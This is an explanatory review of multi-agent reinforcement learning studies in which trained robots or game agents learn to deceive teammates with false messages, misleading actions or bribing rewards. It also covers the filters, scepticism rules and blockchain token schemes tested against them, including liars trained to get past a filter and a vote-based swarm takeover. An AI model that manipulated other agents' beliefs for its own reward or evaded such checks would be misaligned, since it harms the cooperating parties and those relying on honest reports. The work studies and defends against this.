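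Suppose a robot earns a point for each cell it is the first to visit, and can visit one new cell per step. The selfish robot is in a room with eight unvisited cells. A teammate two steps away has finished its own area and can go either to this room or to another, which has none. The teammate goes to whichever room the messages indicate has unvisited cells, and picks a room at random if it gets no message.

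| Selfish robot's message | Selfish robot's points | Teammate's points | Steps to finish the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cells left | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| No message | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| No cells left | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Truthful messages work best for a team that shares its points and values speed, but a selfish robot does best by lying. The robots visit all eight cells in every case, so the lie moves points from teammates to the liar and wastes time.

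Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks:

- In the coverage task, six robots had to visit every free cell of a 24-by-24 grid, with obstacles on 40% of it.
- In the split coverage task, six robots started in the left half of a grid and earned points only in the right half, which they could reach through a single gap.
- In the path-planning task, 16 robots in a small simulated warehouse each had to reach a goal of their own. No two could occupy the same cell, and a robot earned a point for every time step it spent at its goal.

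They tested the selfish robot with its messages switched on and off, and later retrained the team against it. The table gives the average points per robot over 100 trials:

| Task | Robot | Selfish robot's messages off | Selfish robot's messages on | After retraining the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Teammate | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
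| Split coverage | Teammate | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Teammate | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Sending false messages raised the selfish robot's score by 128% in the coverage task, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning, compared with sending no messages. The gain over honest communication was smaller. In path planning, for example, the honest robots in the original cooperative team averaged 29.1 points, and the selfish robot scored about 30% more.

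In the two coverage tasks, lying mostly transferred points from the teammates to the selfish robot, as in the example. With split coverage, the selfish robot gained 63.3 points and its five teammates together lost 63.5. Lying did much more damage in path planning, because the robots relied on the messages to avoid one another. The selfish robot gained 19.9 points, while its 15 teammates together lost about 287.

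The coverage team's drop from its original level is harder to determine. Blumenkamp and Prorok give the cooperative team's average as 67.1 points, but six robots with that average would have 403 points between them, and the grid had only about 346 free cells. Five times 67.1 is 336, close to the totals in the other conditions, so the published average appears to be a total divided by five instead of six. The true figure would then be about 56. The comparison between messages on and off doesn't depend on this average.

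### Whether the messages were lies

Comparing the teammates' performance with the selfish robot's messages on and off provides the control that the strict definition of deception requires. In all three tasks, the teammates did worse with the messages on. In path planning, they even did worse than a team that Blumenkamp and Prorok had trained without any communication, which averaged 22.4 points per robot.

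A message could harm teammates just by confusing them, without containing false information. To find out what the messages meant, the researchers trained another neural network to reconstruct a cooperative robot's observations from its message. The cooperative robots' messages were accurate, but when this interpreter decoded the selfish robot's messages, it produced a map of visited cells or a goal that did not match the robot's real one.

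The interpreter had learned only the cooperative robots' code, so it could have misread a selfish robot that used a different one. But the teammates had learned the same code, and deception depends on how they would interpret the message. The researchers also applied an interpreter to the combined numbers inside the teammates' controllers and found that the false messages had distorted the teammates' picture of which cells the team had already covered.

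In another test, the selfish robot and its teammates worked in separate halves of the grid but could still exchange messages. The selfish robot scored the same with its messages on or off, and the teammates' coverage did not fall while it trained. It learned harmful messages only when it competed with the others for the same cells.

Blumenkamp and Prorok present the lying as something that emerged without their optimizing for it. This is true of the reward, which counted only cells and time at the goal. The training method gave more help. The selfish robot's controller was adjusted by this formula:

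*change in weights* ∝ average of [*A* × Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(*a*ⱼ)]

Here *A* measures how much better the selfish robot did than expected, and πⱼ(*a*ⱼ) is the probability that robot *j* would take the action it took. The symbol ∇ is the direction to change the selfish robot's weights so that action becomes more likely. The sum includes the teammates' actions, which the selfish robot can influence through its messages. Training therefore calculated how each number in a message should change to make teammates act in ways that had benefited the selfish robot.

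That calculation requires access to the teammates' controllers. Even with that access, the selfish robot needed 40 million time steps of training in the coverage task, twice as many as the team had needed to learn to cooperate. A robot that joined a team of strangers would have to find effective lies by trial and error, which could take much longer.

### When the teammates learn too

The selfish robot had also learned to deceive teammates that could not adapt. Those teammates kept responding to messages as if every sender were honest, whereas in the two-corner example, lying stops working once receivers have been lied to enough times.

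When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team resume training, the team's scores recovered almost completely and the selfish robot's fell sharply. In all three tasks, the selfish robot scored lower than it had without communicating before the retraining. Its teammates may have learned to compete with it as well as to ignore its messages. It may also have relied on a strategy that worked only while the others stayed out of its way.

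Retraining requires the team to encounter the liar during training, and the liar could then adapt. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to train both sides together, so their experiment doesn't show whether the messages would become honest, turn into useless noise or include a small but steady number of lies.

### A reward for changing another agent's beliefs

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser rewarded deception directly in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. Their agents were players in a computer game, not robots, and could not send messages, so they could mislead one another only by moving and shooting.

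In the main version of the game, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and kill the general, and one green player harvests trees. Only the red player can see which team the others belong to. Blue players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side, and the red player benefits if they mistake it for a blue or green player.

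The researchers called their method Bayesian belief manipulation. It estimates how an observer who uses Bayes' rule would change its belief about a player's role after seeing the player act. For an action *a*, the belief in the player's true role is multiplied by

ρ = π\*(*a*) / Σ π*z*(*a*)*P*(*z*)

where π\*(*a*) is the probability that a player with the true role would take the action. The sum runs over every role *z*, and *P*(*z*) is the observer's current belief in that role. The player receives a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive if the action makes the true role seem less likely.

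Suppose a blue player knows its own role but nothing about the other five. It starts with a 20% belief that a given player is red, 20% that it is green and 60% that it is blue. The table uses invented probabilities for two actions by the red player:

| Red player's action | Chance if red | Chance if green | Chance if blue | ρ | New belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a tree | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 10% | +0.69 |
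| Shoots towards the general | 60% | 5% | 0% | 4.6 | 92% | −1.53 |

The calculation must also account for what the observer knows. If the blue player doesn't know where the general is, a shot in his direction reveals much less. Each agent therefore learns to predict what the others predict about it.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without. By the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when red had the bonus, and 0.707 when it did not. A blue player that relied only on the number of players in each team would average 0.659.

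The researchers conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. That would meet the strict definition if blue's decisions also suffered. But the 0.617 had a margin of error of ±0.08, so the true figure could be above 0.659. The effect on the game was also small, with red's average score rising from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 (a loss) to +10 (a win).

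Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus. Deception may have been of little use in this game, or too hard to discover. The green player never received a bonus but increasingly hid its role. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pose as green, which made blue hostile to green players, so the real green player had to avoid looking green to survive.

### Misleading rewards and demonstrations

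In some training methods, agents reward one another or a novice learns by watching an expert. Chelărescu (2021) reviewed such methods in *Deception in Social Learning* and argued that they leave learners open to manipulation, because a reward or demonstration keeps affecting an agent's behavior long after the interaction ends.

One of Chelărescu's examples uses Harvest, a simulated game in which agents gather apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. An agent that can give unlimited rewards could reward the others for not exploring and keep most of the apples for itself. If an agent normally earns 5 points by looking for apples and a competitor gives it 6 for staying put, it will learn to stay put, which earns it a higher training reward but no apples.

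This is closer to bribery than to lying, since the agent does receive the 6 points. It becomes deception if rewards from others normally indicate behaviour that is good for the group, as they would in a population trained to cooperate. A misleading demonstration fits the definition more easily. If novices copy experts because experts usually find food, an expert could gain by leading them away from the food.

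Chelărescu reviews work by Lupu and Precup that offers a partial safeguard, which is to deduct the points an agent gives away from its own score. Their agents cooperated best under this rule, and the competitor in the example would profit only if the extra apples were worth more than 6 points. Chelărescu also suggests letting agents refuse rewards from givers with a bad reputation. The review identifies a risk but does not measure it, because it contains no new experiment and most of the studies it covers used agents with similar goals.

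### Checking messages against one another

A robot can sometimes detect a lie without knowing anything about the sender. Two robots side by side should report similar surroundings, so a message that conflicts with those from robots near the sender is suspicious. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter built on this principle.

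The filter first learns from honest robots how closely messages should agree at different distances. It then compares three explanations for each message: it is true, it describes a realistic scene somewhere else, or it describes nothing realistic. The receiver multiplies the message by the probability that it is true, which reduces the influence of doubtful messages. If a robot has a 90% chance of being honest before its message is checked, and a liar would be 20 times as likely as an honest robot to send that message, the probability that it is true is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or 31%.

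Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on the coverage task, again with one selfish robot among six. They measured the team's performance by how much of the grid all six robots had covered after 58 time steps, and the selfish robot's advantage by how much it had covered after 345.

| Liar and filter | Liar's coverage, compared with an average teammate | Team's coverage, compared with an honest team |
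|---|---|---|
| No filter | 430% | 64% |
| Filter, liar trained without it | 82% | 92% |
| Filter, liar trained against it | 238% | 80% |

Without the filter, one lying robot reduced the team's performance to about the level of robots that moved at random. With the filter, a lying robot that had not trained against it covered less ground than its teammates. One that had trained against it still gained a large advantage, though it did less damage than a lying robot did without the filter.

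No filter can stop every lie without also blocking honest messages, because a liar can always make its messages more like honest ones. Mitchell and colleagues therefore judge a filter by the most harm a lie can do after getting past it. A cruder filter, which used the median of the neighbours' messages, blocked so much honest information that a fully cooperative team performed at only 71% of its normal level.

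The filter also has to be set for a realistic number of liars. In another test, eight simulated robots each saw part of a picture and had to decide together whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. With three liars, they were right 71% of the time when the filter allowed for three, but only 52% when it allowed for one, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simpler way to check a message is to wait for a second robot's report. In *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (2023), Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues simulated 25 robots carrying items from a food site to a nest. The robots lost track of their position as they moved, so they corrected their directions with more recent information from others. The researchers programmed one robot to rotate the directions it shared by 90 degrees, while using the correct ones itself.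 This halved the number of items the other 24 collected.

Van Calck and colleagues then made the robots sceptical, so that each used new directions only if they resembled its own or if two different robots sent similar ones. This nearly doubled what the swarm collected under attack, and the lying robot no longer did better than the rest. However, sceptical robots collected less than trusting ones when no robot lied, because they waited longer to correct their mistakes.

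The lying robot in the trusting swarm collected more items than its companions, but it seems it would have collected even more by being honest. It collected fewer than a lying robot in a sceptical swarm, which collected about as many as honest sceptical robots. Those robots collected fewer than trusting robots in a swarm without a liar. Lying therefore helped only if the robot's owner cared about beating the other robots rather than about the number of items collected.

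### Making lies expensive

Other defences limit a robot's influence based on its record. Researchers have tested two of these on physical robots, but they programmed the false messages, so neither test included a robot that could learn to get its messages past the defence.

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) used up to 24 small wheeled robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. "Byzantine" is a computing term for a component that is faulty or malicious. The robots drove around a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on what share of the tiles was white. The correct answer was 25%, but up to nine of the robots always reported 0%.

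A robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate, and the estimate earned tokens only if it was close enough to the swarm's current average. All robots also received a basic income of tokens at longer and longer intervals. Robots that kept reporting 0% eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer take part. The rules ran on a blockchain, a record that the robots maintained together, so no single robot could alter the accounts.

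With nine liars among the 24 robots, a plain average would be 15.6%, an error of 9.4 percentage points. Under the token scheme, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, both in simulation and in five runs with real robots. The swarm took longer to reach agreement when it had more liars.

A token scheme rewards robots for agreement, so dishonest robots can still earn tokens. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots trained a shared model, and dishonest robots submitted models designed to follow the current trend of the training. The dishonest robots earned more tokens than the honest ones, especially when there were three or more dishonest robots.

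In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in the tile-counting scheme when robots could join during a run. The scheme accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the average, so a liar could gradually lower the average by reporting 9 points below it. In a simulated swarm that began with half its members lying, the average fell so far that the scheme rejected accurate estimates from honest newcomers.

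Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot uses its own method to list the members it suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New members can vote only after contributing a certain number of valid estimates.

The length of this probation had a large effect. In one simulation, a swarm began with 12 honest robots, every newcomer was a liar, and two more arrived for each robot removed. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they voted out the honest robots and took over the swarm. When they needed ten valid estimates, liars made up as much as 80% of the swarm at one point, but their share fell below a third by the end. The researchers stopped adding liars for the last 15 minutes, which made this recovery easier.

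They also ran the takeover test with physical robots, once for each combination of probation period and type of liar. The swarm's size changed in roughly the same way as in simulation. In the simulations, the robots sometimes voted out honest members, particularly when the liars' estimates were close to the average. The black and white tiles were in clusters, so an honest robot that had stayed in one part of the arena could report an unusual estimate and look like a liar.
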